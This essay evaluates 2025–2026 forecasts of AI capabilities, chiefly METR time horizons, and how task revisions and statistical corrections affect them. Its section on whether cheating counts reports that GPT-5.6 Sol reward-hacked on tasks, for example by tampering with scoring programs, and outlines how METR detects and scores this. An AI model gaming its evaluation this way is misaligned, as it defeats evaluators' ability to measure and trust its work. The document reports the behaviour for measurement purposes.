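Apollo expected elicitation to help much less on Cybench, the set of hacking tasks. Its forecasts for January 2026 were 55% at the low level and 66% at the high level, and it thought the gap was narrow because few people had tried to optimise agents for this test. The high forecast should be compared with Opus 4.5's 82%, since both concern the best published score. The forecast was 16 points too low, and the odds of success were 2.3 times what Apollo expected.

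The 82% result isn't a fair test of the low forecast, because it comes from a developer's own setup. A fair test would need a late-2025 model in a plain scaffold like Apollo's. On SWE-bench, the developer's setup multiplied the odds by at most 1.6. If the same held here, a plain scaffold would give about 74%, so the low forecast was probably too low as well. However, hacking tasks may not respond to scaffolds in the same way.

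For RE-Bench, the machine-learning research test, Apollo made only a low-elicitation forecast, 0.73, because METR had made little effort to get the best out of the models it tested. The survey question resolved at 1.13, but its rules counted the best of many attempts instead of a single attempt. That is a large change in elicitation, so the gap of 0.40 can't be treated as forecast error.

Apollo expected scores to reach 1, which it calls expert level, around December 2026. But METR's median expert had scored 0.66, so the forecast of 0.73 already put AI agents ahead of that expert. The 95% interval for reaching 1 runs from August 2025 to May 2033. This range of nearly eight years fairly reflects how little data Apollo had, but it is so wide that almost no result could have contradicted it.

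### Ability, thinking time and the ceiling

Apollo got these intervals by bootstrapping. It drew 10,000 random samples from its own data points, refitted the curves to each, and looked at the spread of the results. The intervals therefore reflect the uncertainty from having few models, but not the possibility that future models will differ in kind from the ones in the data.

Nearly all of Apollo's data came from models that had improved mainly through larger pre-training runs. OpenAI's o1, which uses more computing power to think before it answers, appeared in only one scaffold among the high-elicitation scores. Apollo warned that it had not modelled recent advances in this use of computing power, and that some authors therefore thought the estimates too conservative. The high-elicitation forecast for Cybench did prove too low. The low-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench was also too low,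 but mainly because of its starting point. The high-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench was too high, even though reasoning models set the record.

Elo is another weak point, because people who compare chat answers aren't judging whether a model can repair software over dozens of steps. The research proposal *Towards Tractable and High-Resolution Agent Capability Forecasting* doubts for this reason that such ratings capture what agents do. SWE-bench seems especially hard to predict from general ability. Ho and colleagues tried with their own capability scale, which is based on 38 benchmarks rather than people's preferences, and their predictions were too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more heavily for code. A forecast of the best score depends on whichever company specialises most, which a general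 measure of ability will tend to miss.

The forecast also depends on the choice of ceiling, L. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* sets L at 1 for SWE-bench and Cybench and at 1.67 for RE-Bench, somewhat below the 1.82 that AI Digest's notes imply. The choice has little effect on low scores but matters for high ones. With the same starting score of 62% at the end of 2024 and the growth that the 87% forecast required, a ceiling of 95% leads to 84%, and a ceiling of 90% leads to 81%, almost exactly the actual result.

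Adding a 90% ceiling in January 2026 would therefore have seemed to fix the curve, but it would have ruled out any higher score, and Claude Opus 5 reached 97% within eight months.

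## The forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026

METR's time horizon, unlike the percentage scores that Apollo forecast, is suited to forecasting by multiplying a baseline. On 14 January 2026, in the same Planned Obsolescence post as her revenue forecast, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. The longest reported by then was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. She gave a 20% chance that the year-end figure would be under 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over about 40 hours.

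### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR times people on a set of tasks, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates an agent's success to the human time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 170 tasks. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with the rules shown only through examples, takes about an hour. Speeding up a tool for testing share-trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes eight hours.

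METR hired skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to attempt the tasks, and their attempts total 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. METR had no such times for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated how long those would take.

These people were new to the code, so the tasks took them longer than they would take an insider. When METR tried the method on fixes to its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer five hours would take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour.

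The agents then try each task about eight times, or six in METR's more recent evaluations. METR counts each run as a success or a failure and fits this curve for each agent:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is again the logistic function. The fitted parameters are h and β. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

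A hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of five hours and a slope of 0.86, using natural logarithms, would succeed on 88% of half-hour tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 20-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be one hour, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

People often misread a time horizon as the time an agent can work alone, but agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The horizon is also not the longest task an agent can complete, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* loosely describes it that way before explaining the fit. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a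 third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Human time is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* pointed out that Opus 4.5 succeeded on a quarter of the tasks that take two to four hours but on about half of those that take four to 16 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data with a flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two and 30 minutes of human time, but rises steadily with the logarithm of task length outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Cotra's forecast lies entirely above 30 minutes, so a growth rate measured partly on shorter tasks, where difficulty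 barely rises, could be too fast for it.

### Choosing a doubling time and a start date

Going from 4 hours 49 minutes to 24 hours is a multiple of 4.98, or 2.3 doublings. Cotra explained in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She saw signs that growth had sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours.

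Cotra's starting figure depends on the date from which growth is counted. METR's fit to the whole period gives a doubling time of 196 days. At that rate, growth over the 402 days from Opus 4.5's release on 24 November 2025 to the end of 2026 gives a time horizon of 20.0 hours. Counting only the 351 days from her forecast gives 16.7 hours.

METR plots horizons against release dates, so a forecast that uses its doubling time should start from the release date. Counting from January assumes that AI made no progress in the seven weeks after Opus 4.5 came out. But Cotra was predicting the longest *reported* horizon, and METR needs at least a week or two to evaluate a model and skips some models. It added Opus 4.5 to its list on 19 December, 25 days after the release. With the same delay at the end of 2026, the last model reported in time would come out in early December, which allows 377 days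 of growth after the release of Opus 4.5.

| Doubling time | From release (402 days) | Allowing for the delay (377 days) | From the forecast (351 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 20.0 hours | 18.3 hours | 16.7 hours |
| 165 days | 26.1 hours | 23.5 hours | 21.0 hours |
| 109 days | 62.1 hours | 53.0 hours | 44.9 hours |

The two faster doubling times come from METR's fits to more recent models on the same version of the test. The choice of doubling time affects the forecast much more than the start date does. With 402 days of growth, switching from the slowest fit to the fastest triples the forecast, while changing the start date shifts it by at most 17 hours.

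Cotra's median is close to the middle row. Her 80th percentile, 40 hours, is below every number in the bottom row, so she gave the fastest trend less than a 20% chance of continuing. That looks too cautious now, but the evidence for the fast trend was thin. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, another LessWrong post, notes that METR's first suggestion of a speed-up relied on only six data points. After METR updated its estimates, the post put the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, though it also plotted a scenario in which the doubling time returned to the old seven months by the end of 2026. The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. For 2024 models, Kwa and colleagues found that it was 143 days on METR's tasks but only about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified.

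The baseline was even less certain than the growth rate. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That range spans 3.5 doublings, while Cotra expected only 2.3 in the whole year. METR did not believe the upper end, which it attributed to a shortage of long tasks.

Some of this uncertainty cancels out in a forecast. If METR's tasks are unusually easy for their length, every model's horizon is too long, but the growth from one model to the next hardly changes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by varying the human times. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves rose by 28–47% when the analysis took failed human attempts into account, and an error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.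 Cotra could ignore such errors as long as METR kept making the same ones. If METR timed people differently for new tasks, her forecast could be off by a factor of two even if AI progressed as she expected. The doubling time itself could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to better people, a bias that this analysis could not test.

### Twelve hours by February

On 20 February 2026, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Measured in doublings, more than half the growth Cotra had predicted for the year had apparently already happened. The two models' results aren't strictly comparable, because METR had moved to a larger set of tasks in January.

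Cotra, who by then worked at METR, was more impressed by the results on single tasks than by the 12-hour figure, which she did not take literally. The test had 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Outside the test, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, very precisely specified projects that would take one person weeks or months. In March, with ten months left in the year, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks by the end of it. She guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by then.

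To get from 12 to 100 hours, the horizon must double 3.1 times in about 330 days, or once every 108 days. Her revised forecast therefore uses the same growth rate as the bottom row of the table, but starts from a newer baseline.

The two forecasts also differ in what they predict. In January she predicted the longest horizon that METR would report, whereas in March she predicted what METR would find "if we could measure this", and she doubted that her colleagues could build enough long tasks to measure it. If METR reported 30 hours in December, her January forecast would be slightly too low, but that result would not show whether her March forecast was right.

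Cotra also had doubts about extending any doubling time this far. Several people can divide up a month-long project, though they can't usefully share an hour of debugging. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might act as managers and split larger projects into pieces for the others. The horizon could then jump from weeks to years without the usual doublings in between. She expected this to work only in part, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

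One of her colleagues suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long it would take a large team rather than one person. The two times are very similar for the tasks METR had used, which take up to about 20 hours, but they could differ greatly for longer tasks. Steady growth in team time would then look like accelerating growth in solo time, and a forecast with a constant doubling time would be too low.

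### When a test runs out of long tasks

On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours", and noted on the page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Cotra's 20th percentile was 15 hours, so the result ruled out little more than the lowest fifth of her forecast. Nearly four-fifths of her probability lay above 16 hours, where METR couldn't measure reliably.

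She had already said in her January post that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately, and that a result at her 80th percentile would be too long for METR to bound in practice. The reason, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), is that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less.

The curve shows why this matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the longest tasks in a test are 20 tasks of 12 hours each, and that an agent's slope is 0.86 as before. Its horizon is then 12 hours multiplied by its odds of success to the power 1/0.86:

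| Long tasks solved, out of 20 | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12 hours |
| 12 | 19 hours |
| 15 | 43 hours |
| 16 | 60 hours |
| 18 | 154 hours |
| 20 | no finite estimate |

Solving 16 tasks instead of 15 lengthens the estimate by 17 hours. METR's real fit also uses the shorter tasks and has to estimate the slope, but when an agent nearly always succeeds on short tasks, those results give little information about where its success rate drops to half. METR also had to guess the human times for more of the long tasks than the short ones. Near the limit, a few lucky runs may be enough to raise an estimate from 20 hours to 60.

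### Whether cheating counts

In June 2026, METR published three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours. The estimates differ in how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. This cheating is usually called reward hacking, and it means getting a passing score without doing the task as intended, for example by tampering with the scoring program. METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious runs before METR settles their scores.

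A tester can count a run with cheating as a failure, leave it out or count it as a success. Near the top of a test's range, this choice can affect the measured horizon more than anything else. Suppose an agent solves ten of the 20 invented tasks honestly, cheats on eight and fails two. If the eight runs with cheating count as failures, the agent succeeds on half the tasks and has a horizon of 12 hours. Leaving them out gives ten successes out of 12 and a horizon of 78 hours. Counting them as successes gives 18 out of 20 and a horizon of 154 hours.

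METR's highest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is at least 24 times its lowest. That gap is at least 4.6 doublings, twice the growth Cotra had predicted for the whole year. Her question didn't specify how to score cheating, and depending on that choice, the model was either well short of her 24-hour forecast or well past it. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable when the aim is to measure useful work. But a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so the estimate of 11.3 hours could understate what GPT-5.6 Sol can do.

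METR did not consider the three numbers robust, and in mid-August Mythos Preview was still the latest addition to its public list. Its policy is to publish a time horizon once it has an estimate it "can stand behind". By that standard, GPT-5.6 Sol did not settle whether Cotra's forecast was correct.

### The longer tasks of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR presented new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The new set includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original one, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the main result is that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that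 take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

If a working week means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, the result is 1.7 times Cotra's median and at her 80th percentile. As of 20 November, her forecast therefore looks too low, and her revision to over 100 hours looks too high unless the horizon rises sharply in the last weeks of the year. Faisal gives neither an exact horizon nor a success rate, so the size of the error is uncertain. The result still counts despite the change of tasks, because Cotra expected METR to add new ones and had decided not to worry about the effect.

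A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, almost the same as in the fastest of the three earlier fits. This suggests that most of her error came from the growth rate, but properly separating that from error in the baseline would require a time horizon for Opus 4.5 on the November tasks. The human completion times are also less reliable than before, since most of those in the new set are estimates.

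METR also tested models on work that can't be scored automatically, asking them to design AI evaluations for its own research. Its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, with a rating of "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". A time horizon of a working week on software tasks is weak evidence of how well a model can do this kind of work.

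Results from inside AI companies are much lower too. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That would put the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work at around three hours or less. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that extrapolations of METR's results greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He estimates the 80% horizon for real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and says the extrapolated figures are 33 and 41 times higher.

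Naam's evidence that time horizons are shorter on real work is strong, but Cotra was forecasting METR's measurement, which METR warns is "cleaner" than real work. His claim that real-world progress is also much slower is harder to judge. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the longer ones. The odds of completing the shorter tasks have since risen 2.9-fold. Doubling a task's length halved the agents' odds in March and divided them by 1.6 in the later data, so the rise is equivalent to the time horizon doubling 1.5 to 2.3 times in about seven months, or once every three to five months. This is similar to METR's trend. Naam's slower growth is for the 80% horizon, which can lag if agents improve more on hard tasks than on easy ones. OpenAI also cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents.

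### The index forecast made by addition

Cotra's forecast of 169 for the Epoch Capabilities Index avoids most of these problems, because Epoch can add harder benchmarks to the index. She calculated it by adding a year's growth to Google's Gemini 3 Pro's score of 154.

The choice of start date matters here too. At 15.5 points a year, growth over the 351 days from her forecast adds 14.9 points and gives 168.9. Counting from Gemini 3 Pro's release on 18 November 2025 adds 17.3 points and gives about 171. A seven-week mistake in the start date shifts an index forecast by about two points however long the forecast runs, but for a quantity that doubles, the error grows with the horizon.

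In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, a gain of 13 points over Gemini 3 Pro in 289 days. That is 16.4 points a year, slightly faster than Cotra expected. Epoch estimates the trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year, while OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 since August 2025, according to iXBT. Either rate would take the record to about 172 by the end of December. However, the record rises only when a better model comes out, and Epoch's refits could move all these scores slightly.

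Her two forecasts are slightly inconsistent. When Epoch launched the index, each doubling of the horizon corresponded to five index points. At that rate, her expected gain of 15 points implies a horizon of about 39 hours, not 24. Conversely, a 24-hour horizon corresponds to an index score of only about 166. The relation may have shifted since the launch, but 39 hours is close to the working week that METR's November tasks suggest. Checking one forecast against the other in January would have shown that she was either optimistic about the index or cautious about the horizon.

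She also used the index to forecast a single benchmark. A score of 169 corresponded to about 85% on FrontierMath's first three tiers, but she expected about 80% because progress would probably slow near the top of the test.

### The expert panel and the 80% horizon

The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, asked its panel in April and May 2026 about the 80% time horizon instead. The baseline was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was already 89% of the growth that the median expert expected by December, measured in doublings.

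The experts' multiple was 2.27, or 1.18 doublings. Counted from 1 May, that is one doubling every 207 days, the rate Kwa and colleagues had found for 2019 to 2025. With a doubling time of 110 days, the same baseline would have given a forecast of about seven hours. The experts may not have used a doubling time, but their forecast matched the old trend, as Cotra's nearly did in January.

When the experts answered matters as much here as it did for the o3 announcement during the AI Digest survey. An expert who answered 3.4 hours in April expected the 1.5-hour baseline to more than double, while one who gave the same answer knowing the May result expected horizons to grow by only a tenth in almost eight months. We can't tell from the median how many experts, if any, gave that answer knowing the May result, so 3.4 hours is safer to treat as a forecast from the printed baseline than as the experts'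 view of progress after Mythos Preview.

A 50% horizon is four to six times as long as an 80% horizon, so the panel's median 80% horizon of 3.4 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 14 to 20 hours, less than Cotra had expected in January. A 50% horizon of 40 hours in November would mean an 80% horizon of roughly seven to ten hours, about two to three times the panel's median.

METR has plenty of tasks around three hours long, so it could measure Mythos Preview's 80% horizon when it could give only a lower bound for the 50% horizon. This is a clear advantage for forecasters, but the 80% horizon is also more sensitive to careless failures on easy tasks. The commenter on the Opus 4.5 result suspected that the model would have had a far longer 80% horizon if it had not failed some tasks that take people less than a minute. A few such failures flatten the fitted slope, which moves the 80%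 point further below the 50% point, even if the model is no worse at three-hour tasks.

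## Forecasts whose benchmark was revised before they could be checked

Cotra's 24-hour forecast started from the time horizon of 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes) that METR had reported for Claude Opus 4.5. On 29 January 2026, fifteen days after she published the forecast, METR replaced the version of the test that had produced this baseline. On the new version, the same model had a time horizon of 320 minutes.

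### New tasks and new software

METR calls the two versions Time Horizon 1.0 and Time Horizon 1.1. For the new version, it added 73 tasks and removed 15, which took the total from 170 to 228. It also revised 53 tasks. Most of the tasks it removed or revised had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The additional long tasks brought the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 down from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

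METR also switched the software that runs the agents from its own Vivaria to Inspect, developed by the UK AI Security Institute. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed a very different scaffold, and some had never been close enough to the lead to affect the trend.

METR's announcement gives both an old and a new value for seven models:

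| Model | Old version (minutes) | New version (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The revision lowered the estimated horizons of both versions of GPT-4 and raised those of every model from 2025, so the growth between them now looks faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. That means 26% more doublings a year, though METR describes it as 20% faster progress. The horizon now grows 6.9-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold. This shift is more than twice as large as any that ErnestScribbler found by varying the human completion times, so the choice of tasks seems to matter more.

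The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. But METR hadn't re-estimated the values for GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it used the old ones in both fits.

This revision changed the estimated rate of AI progress, although none of the models had improved between the two versions of the test. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* called the faster estimates "the most relevant news" in the update and contrasted them with METR's old doubling time of seven months. Most of that contrast comes from looking only at recent models. For models released since 2024, the doubling time was already 109 days on the old version, and the new version shortened it to 89 days.

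### Separating the software from the tasks

METR ran some models on the same tasks with both programs, which is the kind of paired test needed to work out a conditions factor. For o3, it covered all four combinations:

| Software | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vivaria | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |
| Inspect | 78 minutes | 119 minutes |

If the tasks change first, o3's horizon rises by 23%, and changing the software then adds 3%. If the software changes first, the horizon falls by 17%, and the new tasks then raise it by 53%. Either way, the new tasks account for the increase, but the size of their effect depends on which change comes first.

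Some of these differences are due to chance. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 122 minutes with Vivaria to 164 with Inspect, a rise of a third. But when METR compared each model's scores task by task, it reported significant differences only for GPT-4o and o3, which both did better with Vivaria. METR concluded that the software explained a relatively small share of the changes, and that most came from the tasks and from random variation between runs. None of the 35% fall for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 came from the software, because METR used Vivaria both times.

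Opus 4.5, the source of Cotra's baseline, went from 289 minutes to 270 with the new software and then to 320 with the new tasks. Her conditions factor therefore splits like this:

1.11 = 0.93 (software) × 1.19 (tasks)

### Rebasing a forecast

Rebasing a forecast means keeping the expected multiple and replacing the baseline. Multiplying the new baseline of 320 minutes by Cotra's multiple of 4.98 gives 26.6 hours. If METR had reported 26.6 hours on the new version, Cotra would have been right about growth, even though the result would have been 11% above the number she published. Rebasing separates her view of AI progress from METR's choice of tasks, but it doesn't change the answer to her question, which was about whatever horizon METR reported.

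This works if the multiple is the forecaster's own judgement. If she calculated it from a trend on the old version, she needs a new trend as well as a new baseline. The table shows what happens when she mixes them, using the doubling times since 2024 and the 402 days from the release of Opus 4.5 to the end of 2026:

| Baseline | Old doubling time (109 days) | New doubling time (89 days) |
|---|---|---|
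| Old (289 minutes) | 62 hours | 110 hours |
| New (320 minutes) | 69 hours | 122 hours |

Using the baseline and doubling time from the same version gives a forecast of 62 hours for the old version and 122 hours for the new one. Someone who remembered the December baseline and then read about the 89-day doubling time would get 110 hours, which is 78% too high for the old version and 10% too low for the new one.

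The opposite mistake, combining the new baseline with the old doubling time, is worse if the forecast is checked against the new version. It gives 69 hours, 44% below the consistent forecast. A forecaster who had used the 109-day trend would get the same 69 hours by updating only the baseline, because the multiple would still come from the old tasks.

### Why one conversion factor may not be enough

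The seven models' new horizons range from 0.42 to 1.55 times their old ones. The two versions can therefore give different doubling times, which wouldn't happen if every horizon had changed by the same factor. OSWorld's revision similarly raised one agent's score and lowered another's.

Costa's link allows the factor to change with the horizon. Fitted to seven models, it has a slope of 1.206 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. A slope above 1 means that the differences between models are proportionally larger on the new version. At 1.206, if one model's horizon is twice another's on the old version, it is about 2.3 times as long on the new one. METR's doubling times fit this slope well, since 109 days divided by 1.206 is about 90 days. But this isn't independent confirmation, because both results come from METR's measurements of many of the same models.

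This link converts a forecast to the new version by raising the expected multiple to the power of the slope. Cotra's multiple of 4.98 becomes 6.9, and her forecast becomes 37 hours. The ends of Costa's interval give 27 and 50 hours. If 37 hours were the right conversion, the working week that METR's November results suggest would reflect growth close to what Cotra expected.

Seven models are not enough to settle this. Costa calculates that a study of this size has a 63% chance of detecting a slope as far from 1 as the one he found. Detecting a slope of 1.1 reliably would take about 31 models. Small studies that do find an effect also tend to overestimate it. His method treats the old horizons as exact, although he acknowledges that they are not. His paper is a single-author preprint.

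Costa checked his result by leaving out one model at a time, and the slope stayed between 1.126 and 1.275. That check always leaves at least one early model in the data. The seven pairs in METR's January table give a slope of about 1.26, but it drops to 1.03 without the two versions of GPT-4, both released in 2023. Almost all the evidence for stretching therefore comes from those two models, although the other five, all from 2025, are too few to establish a slope. For those five, a single factor of about 1.23 fits nearly as well as a sloping line, though individual models still differ from it a good deal. Cotra's forecast concerns the other end of the scale, where a slope of 1.03 would turn her 24 hours into 28.

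GPT-4's horizons may have moved so much because they are only a few minutes long. Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a small change in the success rate in that range can move the horizon a long way.

The choice of scale can also affect whether a single factor is enough to convert results between benchmark versions. Costa compared six models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.98 using the logarithm of the odds, but 1.98 using the logarithm of the score. One factor would therefore convert the odds for all six models reasonably well, but no single factor would do the same for their scores. He recommends that anyone revising a benchmark run models from across the old range of scores on both versions.

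### The correction of March 2026

Five weeks after introducing the new version, METR corrected a mistake in its statistics. Until 3 March 2026, its code fitted each agent's horizon and the slope of its success curve, β, by maximising

10 × (how well the curve fits the agent's results) − β²

The second term penalises steep curves. Statisticians often use this kind of penalty, called regularisation, to stop a curve from following random noise, but here it made every curve too shallow. A strong agent has mostly attempted tasks shorter than its horizon, and it usually succeeded. A shallower curve through those results falls to 50% at a longer task length, which overestimates the horizon. The penalty underestimates the horizon of a weak agent, which has mostly attempted tasks longer than its horizon and failed. METR replaced the 10 with 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

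METR reports that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. The 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is the corrected one, and METR first reported about 14.5 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

If the correction reduced Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20%, to 256 minutes, Cotra's rebased forecast would fall from 26.6 hours to 21.3. The correction also brings the horizons of strong and weak models closer together, which lowers the slope of the relationship between the two versions. This may be why Costa, who collected METR's data in August, found a slope of 1.206, while the January values give 1.26.

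The note that explains the correction also tests other ways of analysing the data. Most of them shorten the 50% horizons of recent models:

- **Different curves.** Reasonable alternatives to METR's S-shaped curve lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.
- **Private tasks only.** Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The model did exceptionally well on the public RE-Bench problems, and Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them.
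- **Errors in the human times.** METR's estimates of task length are often wrong by a factor of two or more, and the longest are probably too long. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

In one test, counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6 lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine, even though the change made the model's record strictly better. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the curve dropped more steeply at the long end.

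Changes like these affect the newest models most, so they don't cancel out of the multiple. An error that lengthens only the latest model's estimated horizon makes growth look faster. Opus 4.6's estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, argues that nobody can tell whether this acceleration is real or a statistical artifact. According to METR's note, reasonable alternative analyses generally give results within the published confidence intervals, and the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of analysis.

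### AI 2027's published curve and its model

METR's revision also complicated the grading of *AI 2027*, which came with a forecast of 80% time horizons. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a median doubling time of 4.5 months. It also gave a 40–45% probability that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. Over the 21 months from the end of March 2025 to the end of 2026, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months raises the horizon from 15 minutes to about six hours. If each doubling is 10% shorter, it reaches about 16 hours.

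The scenario itself needed faster growth than either. Lifland later picked a central trajectory from the simulations that matched the scenario's date of March 2027 for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. That trajectory reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Growing from 15 minutes to 120 hours takes 8.9 doublings, or one every 2.4 months on average.

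The pace of 1.04 in Lifland's grading comes from comparing actual horizons with this trajectory. The pace of 0.66 comes from comparing them with the graph he and his colleagues originally published, which contained an error and had a much steeper curve. If both paces are measured in doublings, the published curve had 58% more doublings by the time of the grading than the model did.

The 0.66 is the score for the forecast that readers saw in April 2025, while the 1.04 shows how well the model's growth assumptions had held up. Lifland says that if the team had used its newer model in April 2025, the pace would have been somewhere between the two. He doesn't explain the graph error. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a bug in their simulation code that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way, but they don't connect the bug with the graph.

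Both scores include an adjustment for Time Horizon 1.1, since the forecast used the old version. How much the adjustment matters depends on which model leads when the forecast is graded. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon doubled 2.37 times on the old version and 2.42 times on the new one. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5, it doubled 1.30 times on the old version and 1.84 times on the new. If the forecast had been graded in September 2025, when GPT-5 was METR's leading model, the measured pace would have been 41% higher on the new version than on the old. These figures are for 50% horizons, and the 80% horizons that Lifland graded may have changed by different amounts.

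The model's trajectory also looks less accurate after another year. Because it gets steeper, it can be on schedule in its first year and far too high in its second. If METR's November 2026 results imply an 80% horizon of seven to ten hours, horizons had doubled about five times from the 15-minute baseline by 20 November. That is 54–60% of the 8.9 doublings predicted for the end of December. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks again.

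### LiveCodeBench Pro and its changing problems

METR revises its test occasionally, but LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, changes by design. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the best accuracy that any model would achieve on the "Hard" problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute's report, says that after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the Hard problems for the third quarter of 2025, matching the median forecast for 2030. The institute says that the 2026 question will therefore resolve at 33% or more, regardless of scores on later problem sets.

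The 33% score represented five of 15 problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the four leading models had each solved only one problem at the time of the survey. The best score was therefore 1/15, or 7%, and a forecast of 14% meant expecting one more solved problem. The odds of solving a problem rose sevenfold, compared with the 2.3-fold rise the experts expected.

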